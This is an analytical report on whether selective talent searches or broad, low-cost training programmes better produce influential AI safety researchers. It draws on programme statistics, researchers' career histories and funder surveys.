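# Talent searches and broad training programmes as sources of influential AI safety researchers: what the evidence shows

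## The two strategies and the programmes that followed them

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of it is technical, such as studying how a model works inside, and some concerns the rules that governments and companies should follow. The field is young, and for years it had no standard way to enter. According to EA Cambridge, a local group in the effective altruism movement, newcomers before 2021 spent months or years reading blog posts alone, trying to work out who was working on what.

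Philanthropists have since paid for courses, camps and fellowships. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) puts the total so far at $70 million or more. In 2026 Kairos, a nonprofit that runs several such programmes, raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025), the field's largest philanthropic funder.

A funder who wants more good researchers can support either a talent search or a broad training programme. A talent search spends most of its resources on finding and backing a few people whom its organisers judge in advance to be unusually promising. A broad programme admits many people at low cost per head and relies on their later results to identify the good ones. It is easier to find out which route the people who shaped AI safety took than to work out what funders should infer from it. If most of the field's leaders had attended mathematics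 camps, the camps might have made them leaders, or people who were already likely to become leaders might simply be the kind who go to mathematics camps.

### Why the same belief supports both strategies

Advocates of both strategies tend to start from the belief that returns to talent are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people account for a large share of the total. This clearly supports a search, because if one exceptional student later achieves more than a hundred ordinary entrants, the cost of each place hardly matters. Open Philanthropy renewed its support for SPARC, a summer programme for school students with strong evidence of mathematical or scientific talent, with $560,000 over two years, hoping to expand the horizons of "some students with extremely high potential".

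Kairos holds the same belief but chose nearly the opposite strategy. Until early 2026 it built programmes that could add participants at little extra cost. It looks for the strongest participants after admission instead of before. In SPAR, its part-time research programme, it concentrates on roughly the top tenth of participants, and in Pathfinder, which supports the organisers of university groups, on perhaps the top 30%.

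Supporters of both strategies can agree that talent is unequal. They disagree mainly about how early anyone can recognise exceptional talent and how much it costs to find out by letting people try. A funder who could reliably spot a future research leader at seventeen should search. Otherwise, the funder would do better to pay for many cheap trials, provided they show who can do research. A few weeks of discussing set readings may reveal rather little about that.

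### How selective, and how generous

Real programmes do not fit neatly into two groups, because "narrow" combines two separate things, how selective a programme is and how much it gives each person it admits.

MATS, a mentored research fellowship, is high on both scales. It began as SERI MATS at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) and dates its first programme to the winter of 2021–22. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* records 2,203 applications for summer 2026. A language model screened out people who clearly fell short, and a composite score for skills and experience then cut the pool to 804. Mentors ranked 189, and 126 received offers, or 5.7% of applicants. During the 12-week programme, each fellow gets a mentor, a research manager, housing, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. About three quarters stay on for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months.

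SPARC is at least as selective and gives each participant much less. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Teaching Today's AI Students to Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders* (2018), five AI researchers and safety advocates founded it in 2012: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Andrew Critch, Anna Salamon and Yan Zhang. In *SPARC 2013 curriculum development workshop*, Critch described it as a camp for students with top national rankings in mathematics competitions. It is free to attend and lasts ten or eleven days. SPARC puts the cost at $100,000 to $150,000 a year for about 30 students, or roughly $3,300 to $5,000 each, compared with $27,000 for a single MATS fellow's stipend and computing budget.

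BlueDot Impact's online courses are designed to be cheap per participant, but they do not admit everyone who applies. They grew out of an AI safety discussion group in Cambridge. Attendance was irregular and newcomers tended to stop coming, so the researcher Richard Ngo offered to write a structured curriculum. In summer 2021, EA Cambridge accepted 168 of about 260 applicants for seven weeks of discussion in groups of around five. BlueDot Impact now counts more than 10,000 alumni of its courses, which take 25 to 40 hours. According to BlueDot Impact's *Is the AGI Strategy course right for you?*, it rejects more than half of applications to that introductory course. It rejects about 75% of applicants to its course on governing frontier AI, mostly because it thinks they have applied to the wrong course.

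SPAR and AI Safety Camp fall between these cases. In both, newcomers work on a real project for about three months without having to move. Kairos, which took over SPAR in its fifth round, says participants work 5 to 20 hours a week under an experienced researcher. Kairos had 309 participants on 80 projects in autumn 2025. AI Safety Camp runs online, and its teams work on projects the organisers have chosen beforehand. In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen reports 405 applications for the previous edition's 32 projects. When the camp can afford stipends, it pays $1,000 to a team member and $1,500 to a project lead.

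University groups are the widest programmes of all. They are student-run clubs that hold reading groups, talks and retreats. In a job notice, *Founding Generalist*, Kairos said that it supported a network of nearly 100 groups. Khire, yix and colleagues, in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, advise organisers to look for promising members during the introductory course and then invest heavily in them, which amounts to mixing the two strategies by running a small talent search inside a wide programme.

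The last column of the table is a rough judgement from these facts.

| Programme | Founded | Intake | Acceptance rate | Length | Selectivity; support per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 2012 | About 30 a year | Not published | 10–11 days | High; moderate |
| MATS | Winter 2021–22 | About 120 per cohort | 5.7% (summer 2026) | 12 weeks, often with 6–12 months more | High; high |
| SPAR | By 2024 | 309 (autumn 2025) | 13–33% (autumn 2025) | 3 months, part-time | Moderate and rising; moderate |
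| AI Safety Camp | 2018 | 32 projects (10th edition) | Not published | 3 months | Uncertain; low to moderate |
| BlueDot Impact courses | 2021, in Cambridge | 10,000+ alumni in all | Under 50% (AGI Strategy), about 25% (governance) | 25–40 hours | Low to moderate; low |
| University groups | Varies | Nearly 100 groups in one network | Not published | Varies | Low; low for most, high for a few |

Acceptance rates are a poor guide to how strong an applicant must be to get in, because they also depend on who applies. If only competition winners apply to SPARC, it could admit a large share of them and still be the most selective programme in the table. SPAR's range reflects how many projects people applied to. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to six to ten, because each mentor decides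 separately.

The acceptance rate also depends on how many people apply. Kairos received 6,000 applications for SPAR's latest round in 2026, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to take well over 500 people. If each person applied only once, the acceptance rate would be a little above 8%, close to that of MATS. Kairos also reports that many more of the applications were weak. A broad programme can therefore come to look like a talent search even if its organisers' aims stay the same.

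### One career, several programmes

Many people attend several of the programmes in the table in turn, so the programmes compete with each other less than rivals would. A student might first encounter AI safety in a university reading group, take an online course, join a SPAR or AI Safety Camp project and then win a place at MATS. EA Cambridge designed its 2021 course to fill the gap between popular introductions and frontier research, and listed MATS, then new, among the further steps the field needed.

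Organisers of later programmes often expect applicants to have taken earlier steps. ML4Good, which runs short residential bootcamps, looks for people who have made a start, such as through a BlueDot course or a local university group. One former project lead at AI Safety Camp described it as a place where well-read but inexperienced people can prove themselves before something like SPAR. The order isn't fixed, though. *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*, a list from the Cambridge fellowship ERA, includes one researcher who had helped run a student group and completed two other training programmes, and another who had a doctorate and had already been through MATS.

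In *Where do AI safety fellows go?* Chris Clay tried to measure this movement between programmes by going through the profiles of 647 people who had attended one of nine fellowships, most of them in research. Of these people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. MATS tends to come after other fellowships: 33 of its 218 alumni in the data had done one before it and 15 did one after. Thirteen people had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, 9 between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and 7 between MATS and ARENA, a technical training programme.

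The true overlap is probably larger. Clay could see only what people had posted on LinkedIn, which he thinks covers a third to a half of all alumni, and people are less likely to list the junior programmes they attended. The count also leaves out most reading groups and introductory courses.

This matters for funders because the organisers of every programme on someone's path can report that person as a success. For example, Ellen's fundraising page for AI Safety Camp lists among the camp's alumni two founders and four employees of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. In a reply to Thomas-Walters, MATS quotes Marius Hobbhahn, one of Apollo's founders, as saying that Apollo would not exist without MATS.

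If Apollo's founders needed both the camp and the fellowship, the organisers of each can truthfully say that Apollo would not exist without their programme. A funder who adds up these claims will count two organisations instead of one. Adding success stories across programmes therefore gives a total larger than the number of successes, even when everyone reports honestly.

### Who counts as influential

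An influential researcher is someone who led a research agenda, team or organisation that others in AI safety built on. Whoever lists these researchers needs to fix the rule for inclusion before looking at anyone's background. Starting from olympiad medallists and counting how many became influential would make talent searches look excellent, and starting from former reading group members would favour broad training programmes in the same way.

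Citations are the easiest measure to collect. MATS reports more than 150 papers by its participants, with over 7,800 citations. But a citation shows only that other people used or discussed the work, not that it made AI safer. One commenter on Thomas-Walters's audit gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the widely used method of training a language model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers still disagree about whether it has helped or harmed safety, so its most cited contributors may have made AI less safe.

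Leading a team or organisation comes closer to the definition. MATS says that 10% of its alumni who graduated before 2025 have co-founded an AI safety organisation, and Ellen credits AI Safety Camp alumni with founding ten. But founding an organisation takes funding as well as ability, and it happens before the organisation has achieved anything. A two-person group that closes after a year therefore counts as much as an organisation whose methods the whole field adopts.

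Peer judgement, which means asking established researchers to name the people whose work mattered, can pick up contributions that leave no paper or job title. It also reflects whom the field tends to admire. The essay *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the community gives researchers and prolific writers more status than founders and people who build up the field. The writer founded an AI safety organisation and admits the obvious conflict of interest. If the complaint is even partly right, a survey of peers would miss some people whom a count of founders would include, so a name that appears on all three lists is a safer choice than a name on only one.

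### What a programme adds

A programme's effect on its alumni depends on what would have happened to the same person, or the same job, without it (the counterfactual). Even a perfect list of influential alumni would not show this. The treatment effect is the part of alumni success that the programme causes, and the selection effect is the part that comes from whom it admits.

If 80 of a fellowship's 100 fellows go on to work in AI safety, its hit rate, the share of participants who reach the stated outcome, is 80%. If 60% of equally strong people who did not attend also enter the field, the treatment effect is 80 minus 60, or 20 percentage points. The fellowship added 20 people to the field. The other 60 would have entered anyway, so their success reflects good selection.

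The fellows have to be compared with *equally strong* people. If only 30% of all rejected applicants entered the field, comparing the fellows with them would suggest an effect of 50 percentage points, more than double the real one, because many rejected applicants are weak.

The 80% in this example happens to match the share of its pre-2025 alumni that MATS says work directly in AI safety. The 60% is invented. Nobody knows the real figure for any of these programmes. Thomas-Walters audited 17 of them, including every one in the table except SPARC and the individual university groups, and found that none had published a comparison group.

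This problem especially affects talent searches, because the better the organisers are at spotting promise, the more likely it is that the people they choose would have done well anyway. It also affects broad programmes, because participants select themselves. Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot's AI safety course, said in 2024 that people take such a course because the subject already interests them (quoted in Thomas-Walters).

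Counting the people who enter the field also ignores how soon they enter it. In reply to the audit, a MATS representative said the fellowship mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and doesn't aim to be the deciding factor in every hire. A fellow who would otherwise have entered the field a year later adds nothing to the 20 points above, but the extra year of a good researcher's work is worth paying for.

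The job also has a counterfactual. Thomas-Walters asks whether the employer would have found someone equally good if the graduate had never applied. If so, the programme has changed who holds the post but the field has gained no one, even if the graduate would have had no career in the field without it.

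## How influential researchers entered the field

The careers of people who already shape AI safety are the most direct evidence of where such people come from. We first give the rule we used to choose whose careers to examine.

Each of the twenty people in the table below has led safety work at a leading AI company or a national AI institute, founded or run an organisation that does AI safety research, or been the lead author or a principal designer of work that other safety researchers use widely. The table includes all eight people named as successful founders in research-heavy roles in *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by Ryan Kidd of MATS. The other twelve are a sample that leans towards people with fuller public biographies. The table leaves out some who qualify, such as Lilian Weng, Mia Glaese and Saachi Jain, who have all led safety work at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI folds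 safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

The fullest accounts come from two collections. *How to become an AI safety researcher* (2022) draws on interviews with eleven people, including Alex Turner, Dan Hendrycks and Ethan Perez. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) collects nine career stories, including those of Neel Nanda and Marius Hobbhahn.

The date of entry is the date of a person's first known safety work, which can come long after they first read about AI safety. Hobbhahn, for example, received a book on the subject in 2015 and started research in 2022. "Not known" means that the information is missing from the biographies and interviews used for the table.

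| Entry | Researcher | Reason for inclusion | Training | First contact | First paid role on record | Programme attended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Self-taught | Not known | MIRI, about 2000 | None open yet |
| Before 2015 | Nick Bostrom | Founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | Philosophy | Not known | University of Oxford | None open yet |
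| Before 2015 | Paul Christiano | Helped design reinforcement learning from human feedback; founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Mathematics degree, MIT; doctorate, Berkeley | Not known | OpenAI, 2017 | None as a student; SPARC instructor |
| Before 2015 | Jacob Steinhardt | Co-founded Transluce, which studies AI models' behaviour | Doctorate, Stanford | Not known | Not known | None as a student; SPARC instructor |
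| 2015–2020 | Stuart Russell | Founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | Computer science | Not known | CHAI, 2016 | None; already a professor |
| 2015–2020 | Jan Leike | Led alignment research at OpenAI | Doctorate in machine learning, Australian National University | Not known | FHI, then DeepMind | Not known |
| 2015–2020 | Owain Evans | Founded Truthful AI | Doctorate, MIT | Not known | FHI | Not known |
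| 2015–2020 | Dan Hendrycks | Founded the Center for AI Safety | Computer science degree; doctorate, Berkeley | Advice from an acquaintance in first year of college | Doctoral research | None mentioned |
| 2015–2020 | Buck Shlegeris | Runs Redwood Research | Not known | Not known | Not known; co-wrote a safety paper in 2018 | Not known |
| 2015–2020 | Beth Barnes | Founded METR, which tests AI models | Not known | Not known | A leading AI company | Not known |
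| 2015–2020 | Adam Gleave | Founded FAR.AI | Doctorate, Berkeley | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| 2015–2020 | Ben Garfinkel | Has led the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Not known | Not known | FHI | Not known |
| 2015–2020 | Jade Leung | Co-founded GovAI; vice chair of the UK's AI Security Institute and, until September 2026, its technology chief | Engineering; later study at Oxford | Not known | GovAI | Not known |
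| 2015–2020 | Amanda Askell | Leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic | Doctorate in philosophy, New York University | Not known | OpenAI | Not known |
| 2015–2020 | Alex Turner | Lead author of work on power-seeking in AI | Doctorate in AI | Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, 2016 | CHAI internship, 2018 | CHAI internship |
| 2015–2020 | Ethan Perez | Lead author of work on using language models to find each other's faults | Computer science degree; doctorate, New York University | Career advice from 80,000 Hours | Doctoral research | None mentioned |
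| 2015–2020 | Jacob Hilton | Has run ARC | Not known | Not known | OpenAI, 2018 | Not known |
| 2015–2020 | Neel Nanda | Leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind | Degree, Cambridge | Yudkowsky's fan fiction, aged 14 | FHI internship, about 2020 | ESPR as a student; three internships |
| Since 2021 | Marius Hobbhahn | Founded Apollo Research | Cognitive science and computer science; doctoral work in machine learning | Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, 2015 | Research grant, 2022 | MATS, 2023 |
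| Since 2021 | Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems at OpenAI, 2024–2026 | Not known | Not known | OpenAI, 2021 | Not known |

### Most programmes came too late for these people

None of the four people who entered before 2015 could have attended SPARC, MATS, AI Safety Camp or an AI safety course as a newcomer. SPARC, which takes school students, opened in 2012, the year Christiano finished his first degree. *AI Safety Research Camp*, the proposal that led to AI Safety Camp, scheduled a small first event for April 2018. The Cambridge course began in 2021, and MATS first took open applications in summer 2022.

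At least five of the 14 people in the middle group (Askell, Hilton, Nanda, Perez and Turner) had some programme open to them, because they first worked on safety in 2018 or later. Both people in the last group also had one open to them. Three of these seven are known to have attended a programme. Turner was an intern at CHAI, Nanda went to ESPR (the European counterpart of SPARC) and Hobbhahn went to MATS. Perez's story mentions no programme, and there is no information on the other three.

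Of the seven influential researchers who clearly had the chance to attend a training programme, three (43%) did. The share would be 86% if the three unknown cases also attended. These numbers are too small to support an estimate, and more than seven people may have had the chance. Dividing by all 20 researchers would give 15%, but that figure is wrong in principle because it includes people who entered the field before the programmes existed.

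Only two of the 20 entered after 2020, although most people now in the field joined recently. According to *Building the field of AI safety*, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing AI risk in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025. Early entrants have had longer to become influential. They also had less competition, so it was possible to start the first organisation of its kind. The scarcity of MATS alumni among today's leaders is therefore weak evidence against MATS. Similarly, the early leaders' success without programmes doesn't show that a newcomer in 2026 could manage without one.

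### Students and instructors at SPARC

SPARC's connection to the field's leaders is less impressive when its staff are counted separately from its students. Two of its founders, Christiano and Steinhardt, taught there, as did John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. *AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt* (Kumar, 2016) reports that Steinhardt gave classes on machine learning, Christiano on doing good effectively and Schulman on optimisation.

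SPARC can't be credited with finding these three as students, because they were already capable researchers when they taught there. Of the 20 people in the table, none is known to have attended SPARC as a student, and only Nanda is known to have attended ESPR, a camp SPARC inspired, when he was 17 or 18. The real number of students from the two camps could be higher, since professional biographies often omit summer camps attended during school years, and ten entries in the table have no information on programmes.

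The instructors' own schooldays offer some support for the idea behind SPARC. Christiano won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2008, Schulman was in the US Physics Olympiad team, and Perez competed in mathematics at school. A funder looking for future researchers among olympiad students would have had Christiano and Schulman in the pool, along with many medallists who never worked on AI safety. Biographies of the successful few don't show how many such medallists there were, or whether a camp would have changed anything for Christiano, who reached the field without one.

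### Interest usually came before the programme

The 2022 interviews cover a wider range of careers than the table. All eleven interviewees had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and all knew of effective altruism or the rationalist community, a movement concerned with clear reasoning that formed partly around Yudkowsky's essays. Three said *Superintelligence* was important to their decision to work on AI safety, and three said the same of writing by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation.

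Going by their individual stories, seven of the eleven attended an early-career programme, mostly small internships, fellowships and workshops at MIRI, CHAI or FHI. All seven were already interested before they attended. Turner had read *Superintelligence* and worked through much of the mathematics that MIRI recommended before he applied to CHAI. John Wentworth had spent years thinking about agency on his own while working as a data scientist. He left his job in 2018, went to MIRI's summer fellowship and then won a grant for independent research. Ramana Kumar had been reading the rationalist forum LessWrong since 2008 when he applied for a MIRI workshop. The people he met there became collaborators, one collaboration won a grant, and DeepMind later hired him for its new safety team.

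For these people, the programme seems to have turned an existing interest into research, contacts or a job. That is a real contribution, and many interested people probably give up at this step. But it doesn't show that the programme persuaded them to care about AI safety. Vael Gates comes closest to being an exception. Gates started a neuroscience doctorate at Berkeley and first encountered AI safety through CHAI, but later combined it with social science and asked not to be counted as an AI safety researcher.

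Books and essays did more to persuade people to join the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many of today's most prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's essays and fan fiction with helping them decide to join. Writing of this kind fits neither funding strategy well. Like a broad programme, a book reaches people without screening them first, and each extra reader costs almost nothing. But the writer never learns who most of the readers are, so nobody can follow up with them unless they turn up somewhere else.

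The eleven interviews can also make a doctorate seem more necessary than it is. At least ten of the interviewees had started one, which might lead a funder to look for doctoral students. One commenter checked the research staff at three safety organisations and found that 1 in 8 had started a doctorate at Redwood, 5 in 11 at MIRI and half at ARC. Another had surveyed Anthropic's technical staff and found that 12 of 24 had doctorates, nine of them in physics and none in machine learning. The interviewer had warned that the eleven were not a random sample.

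### Dividing the credit among several steps

Bergal's nine stories show how many steps can come between a first interest and a career. The table below counts each book, group, course, event, grant, internship or period of study as one step, and leaves out ordinary degrees. Other ways of counting would give slightly different totals.

| Person | Steps before the role | Number of steps | Role | What the person credits |
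|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marius Hobbhahn | *Superintelligence*; personal grant; MATS | 3 | Founder, Apollo Research | Early peers, the grant, MATS, advice from people in the Bay Area, start-up funding |
| Adam Kaufman | Harvard reading group; retreat; MATS | 3 | Researcher, Redwood | The group, one conversation at the retreat, interning at Redwood |
| Max Nadeau | Harvard contacts; retreat; teaching at a bootcamp; Redwood internship | 4 | Grantmaker, Coefficient Giving | The retreat and the Harvard community |
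| Catherine Brewer | 80,000 Hours; a book on effective altruism; Oxford group; ERA fellowship; GovAI fellowship | 5 | Grantmaker, Coefficient Giving | Friends at Oxford and the GovAI fellowship |
| Gabriel Wu | A book on existential risk; Harvard discussion group; workshop; bootcamp; leading the Harvard group; work with ARC | 6 | Alignment researcher, OpenAI | Harvard students who picked him out; visiting a research centre |
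| Rachel Weinberg | School friends; university group; running retreats; a futurism conference; time off to study; another conference | 6 | Founder, The Curve conference | School friends, the futurism conference, the decision to start The Curve |
| Aric Floyd | Charity research; online summit; community work at MIT; workshop; teaching at two programmes | 6 | Video host, 80,000 Hours | Personal invitations and the workshop |
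| Neel Nanda | Fan fiction; ESPR; Cambridge group; careers call; three internships | 7 | Researcher, Anthropic, then Google DeepMind | Most of these, without ranking them |
| Ryan Kidd | Fan fiction and LessWrong; Queensland group; a book on existential risk; online course; MATS reading group; workshop; MATS research phase | 7 | Director, MATS | Queensland group first, MATS research phase last |

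The nine stories begin with books, websites, friends and university groups. In six of them, the final step was a selective internship or fellowship, three of which were at MATS. Whether these cases support broad outreach or selective fellowships therefore depends on whether the first or the last step gets the credit.

Crediting every influence a person could not have done without can count the same career more than once, as with Apollo's founders. Kaufman told Bergal that being around people at Harvard who planned to work on AI safety was probably necessary for him to take it seriously. He thought a hot tub conversation with Buck Shlegeris at a retreat had probably made the difference in his getting his present job, and he called the chance to intern at Redwood necessary too. If he is right about all three, the group, the retreat and the internship could each be credited with his whole career.

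A funder needs to know what would happen if one of the three steps disappeared, and crediting each with a third of a researcher doesn't show that. Removing a step would lose the whole career if every step was necessary, but might lose almost nothing if another step could have taken its place. Kaufman's account suggests that some substitutes existed. In Bergal's edited version, he needed the Redwood internship, "through MATS or otherwise", so MATS may have been one of several ways to get it.

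It is harder to see what could have replaced the support Hobbhahn received. He said the grant removed his worries about money and job security, and that it was encouraging in itself that someone was willing to bet on him. MATS then gave him time to settle on a research agenda and find the first members of Apollo's team. People in the Bay Area, including his MATS mentor Evan Hubinger, encouraged him to start the company, and philanthropists supplied the starting capital. It is about equally plausible that Apollo needed MATS and that it needed the other funders, and Hobbhahn's account gives no basis for ranking them.

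Kidd, the director of MATS, ranked seven influences on him and put the MATS research phase last, although it was the most intensive programme on the list. His university's effective altruism group came first. His unsuccessful application to the Center on Long-Term Risk came sixth, because preparing it introduced him to ideas he still uses. He says that the MATS reading group led to the research phase, which launched his career, so the low rank doesn't mean that the programme was dispensable.

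Some effects are too diffuse to capture in a ranking. A MATS mentor who commented on *AI safety undervalues founders* described a 2017 internship with Owain Evans as three months of sitting around and thinking. It produced some blog posts but nothing that would impress an evaluator, who would probably have judged it a failure at the end of that summer. The mentor believes the internship encouraged deeper thinking about AI safety afterwards, but found it hard to assign specific credit.

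Several people also describe influences that sped up their entry into the field rather than caused it. Brewer guessed that having friends at Oxford meant taking AI safety seriously about six months earlier. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that a grant and a fellowship had made him useful much faster, though he would probably have got into the field eventually. In a list of alumni, someone who entered the field six months sooner because of a programme counts the same as someone who would never have entered without it.

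### Being noticed inside a broad programme

The stories include something like a talent search, though mostly after people had joined a broad programme. Wu gave much of the credit to students in the Harvard group, who noticed him, told him to apply for things and made sure he didn't drift away. Floyd credited personal approaches from well-established people, which persuaded him that he had something unusual to offer. Nadeau met a Redwood researcher at a retreat, got an offer to teach at a bootcamp and had three weeks to learn the material. He stayed in the area for six weeks instead of the three days he had planned.

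Other people spotted these researchers once they had turned up, so nobody needed to recognise them at seventeen. This supports taking in a wide group and watching closely for promise within it. It also means that a good deal depended on who happened to be there. Nadeau called his invitation to the retreat "extremely random".

Personal contact helps partly because it makes hiring easier for employers in a small field. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research team, told Transformer that taking on someone he already knows is much easier than vetting a stranger. A retreat can therefore get someone a job by introducing them to an employer, without making them better at research.

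### Who chose the stories

Bergal works on the team at Coefficient Giving that funds MATS, BlueDot Impact, university groups and many of the other programmes in these stories. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and Bergal argues in the post that more people should do this kind of work. Bergal chose the nine people, acknowledges that they are somewhat cherry-picked, and had an AI model summarise most of their accounts. Two of the nine now work at Coefficient Giving. Only four (Nanda, Hobbhahn, Kaufman and Wu) are in technical research roles, so the post is better evidence about how people enter the wider field than about how influential researchers do.

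Bergal looked for people who had started safety-related work within the past five years and were already doing something visibly useful, which excludes slow starters and people whose work has not yet proved useful. Most of the influences on those selected date from 2022 or earlier, when newcomers more often entered the field through effective altruism. Bergal cautions against assuming that the same activities work equally well now.

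These stories are still good evidence that a reading group, a grant or a retreat can matter, and of how. They can't show how often, because they leave out everyone who joined the same Harvard group, went to the same retreat and then took a job in finance. Nanda almost accepted a full-time offer from the trading firm Jane Street. If he had taken it, ESPR and the Cambridge group would have looked like wasted money in his case.

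They also leave out people whom a programme sent in the wrong direction. Another commenter on Kidd's essay helped MIRI recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020. The commenter's clearest effect was on a participant who arrived with little interest in AI safety and left saying they would work on it. A few months later, the participant quit their job and joined OpenAI, where they have worked on making its models more capable ever since.

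## Surveys of what drew people into the field

In 2020, as Open Philanthropy, and again in 2023, Coefficient Giving asked hundreds of people how reading groups, grants and other influences had shaped their careers. In the 2023 results, university groups ranked first, and programmes that search for exceptional people ranked near the bottom. University groups have had many times more participants than any summer camp, so they would be mentioned more often even if each participant gained less. The ranking is therefore weaker evidence for broad programmes than it first appears.

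### Whom the funder asked

Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes the 2020 survey that Rose and Claire Zabel ran for Open Philanthropy. They wanted to hear from people who did, or might do, work to protect the long-term future and whose careers looked especially valuable, so they asked advisers for names. According to Open Philanthropy, the advisers' fields included technical AI safety, biosecurity, emerging technologies and building up the effective altruism and rationalist communities. Advisers were supposed to suggest only people worth a few hours of the adviser's own time each year. Some advisers worked at organisations that the survey asked about.

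Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied, a high rate for a questionnaire that took about three hours, even with a $200 payment. Refusals therefore did little to distort the results. The choice of whom to invite matters much more. Most people were invited because the funder or its advisers already knew and thought well of them, so a good researcher outside those circles had little chance of being included.

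The 2023 survey had 329 respondents. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes them as employees of AI companies, staff at technical, policy and training organisations, and promising early-career people. Bergal says the team found them ad hoc, partly through organisations that themselves bring people into the field. If a programme supplies the names of its own alumni, more respondents will credit that programme.

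Both surveys covered work on global catastrophic risks in general, which include engineered pandemics as well as AI, and the published results do not list researchers' influences separately. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a careers guide from 80,000 Hours, describes the 2023 survey as one of several hundred people "in the field", but some of them worked in policy or recruitment, and others had not yet started a career.

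Survey results can depend a lot on who is asked. In 2022, 80,000 Hours asked its own users which resource had most influenced their careers, and 61% chose 80,000 Hours. In the funder's 2023 survey, only 20% of respondents put it in their top four. The wording differed, but most of the gap probably arose because 80,000 Hours surveyed people who already used its service.

### What respondents named

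The 2023 question was open-ended. Respondents listed the four most important influences on their careers, such as a partner or natural curiosity, and the funder's staff sorted the answers by hand. The table gives the most common answers and some less common ones that are relevant to the choice between the two strategies.

| Influence | Share naming it in their top four | Number of respondents (of 329) |
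|---|---|---|
| Any programme or organisation the team was funding | 60% | Not published |
| University groups | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences (EA Global and EAGx) | 12% | 38 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% | 37 |
| ESPR | 2% | 7 |
| Redwood Research's machine-learning bootcamps | 2% | 7 |
| SERI MATS | 2% | 6 |
| Atlas Fellowship, for talented school students | 2% | 6 |
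| Online AI safety course (now BlueDot's) | 2% | 5 |

The 60% figure that people quote is of little use for choosing between strategies because it combines ESPR and MATS with university groups and conferences. It also partly reflects how much the team funds. If a funder supports most of the ways into a field, its grantees will have played a part in most careers there, whether or not the grants were well chosen.

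Survey respondents mentioned Yudkowsky's writing more often than ESPR, MATS, the Atlas Fellowship and the online course combined. This fits the career stories, in which books and essays often came first.

In the 2020 survey, respondents first wrote freely about what had increased the good they expected to do, compared with siblings or classmates of similar ability, and picked their top four factors. They then rated 34 organisations, bodies of writing and meeting places that Open Philanthropy had listed. Open Philanthropy gave an influence 1 point if it had slightly helped someone, 3 if it had helped and 10 if it had helped a lot, with matching negative scores for harm. It called the totals "impact points".

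Before the survey, Rose and Zabel thought it plausible that a few efforts had done more than 100 times as much as the rest. The results were much more even. The highest-scoring of the 34 efforts got about 40 times as many points as the lowest, and none got more than 10% of the total.

The scoring explains some of this evenness. The highest score a respondent could give was ten times the score for slight help, even for an influence that had changed the course of their career. The funder had also picked the 34 items in advance, so efforts too obscure or unsuccessful to make the list never received a low score. Still, Rose saw a similar pattern in three other measures, two of them based on free-text answers, so the points scale can't explain all of it.

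The spread can be even across programmes but very uneven across people, and advocates of talent searches usually have the unevenness across people in mind. Rose and Zabel believed their respondents differed a great deal. With help from advisers, they weighted each person by the estimated value of their career. Most weights were below 100, but a few were far higher.

Counting exceptional people more heavily mostly didn't change the order of the list of influences, as it should have if they had come into the field by a route of their own. Influences that had helped many respondents had generally also helped many of those with the highest weights. OpenAI was the clearest exception, because its employees had high weights and tended to credit their employer. The overall similarity may be the most useful result in either survey for a funder choosing between a search and a broad programme, and it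 mildly favours a broad programme. But nobody outside the project can check it, because the weights are secret. The funder also calls the weights guesses, and people who had been in the field longer tended to get higher ones.

A good deal of influence came from neither kind of programme. When Rose divided the credit for top factors, roughly 30% went to direct contact with particular people, compared with 40% to organisations, 15% to writing and 10% to groups and online forums. Open Philanthropy found that 36% of respondents had first encountered the ideas through someone they knew. No single person had introduced more than two of them, so a funder could hardly have paid a few well-connected people to make these introductions.

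### A broad route through selective universities

University groups take almost anyone who turns up, but the successful ones were at selective universities. Respondents in 2020 mentioned 66 groups, including city groups. According to Open Philanthropy, the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44% of all the impact points for groups, or 53% after weighting.

Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, reports that 61% of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. This figure includes graduate students, some of whom probably chose Oxford because research institutes on these subjects were already there. Undergraduate study is a better guide to where the field finds newcomers, and there the share was 44%, about three times the 15% in a 2019 survey of the wider effective altruism community.

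The broad route into the field therefore ran largely through highly selective universities. A reading group at Harvard can be open to everyone because Harvard's admissions office has already turned most applicants away. In effect, the funder got the benefit of a talent search without paying for one. The success of these groups is little indication of what the same reading list would achieve at a university with ordinary entry standards.

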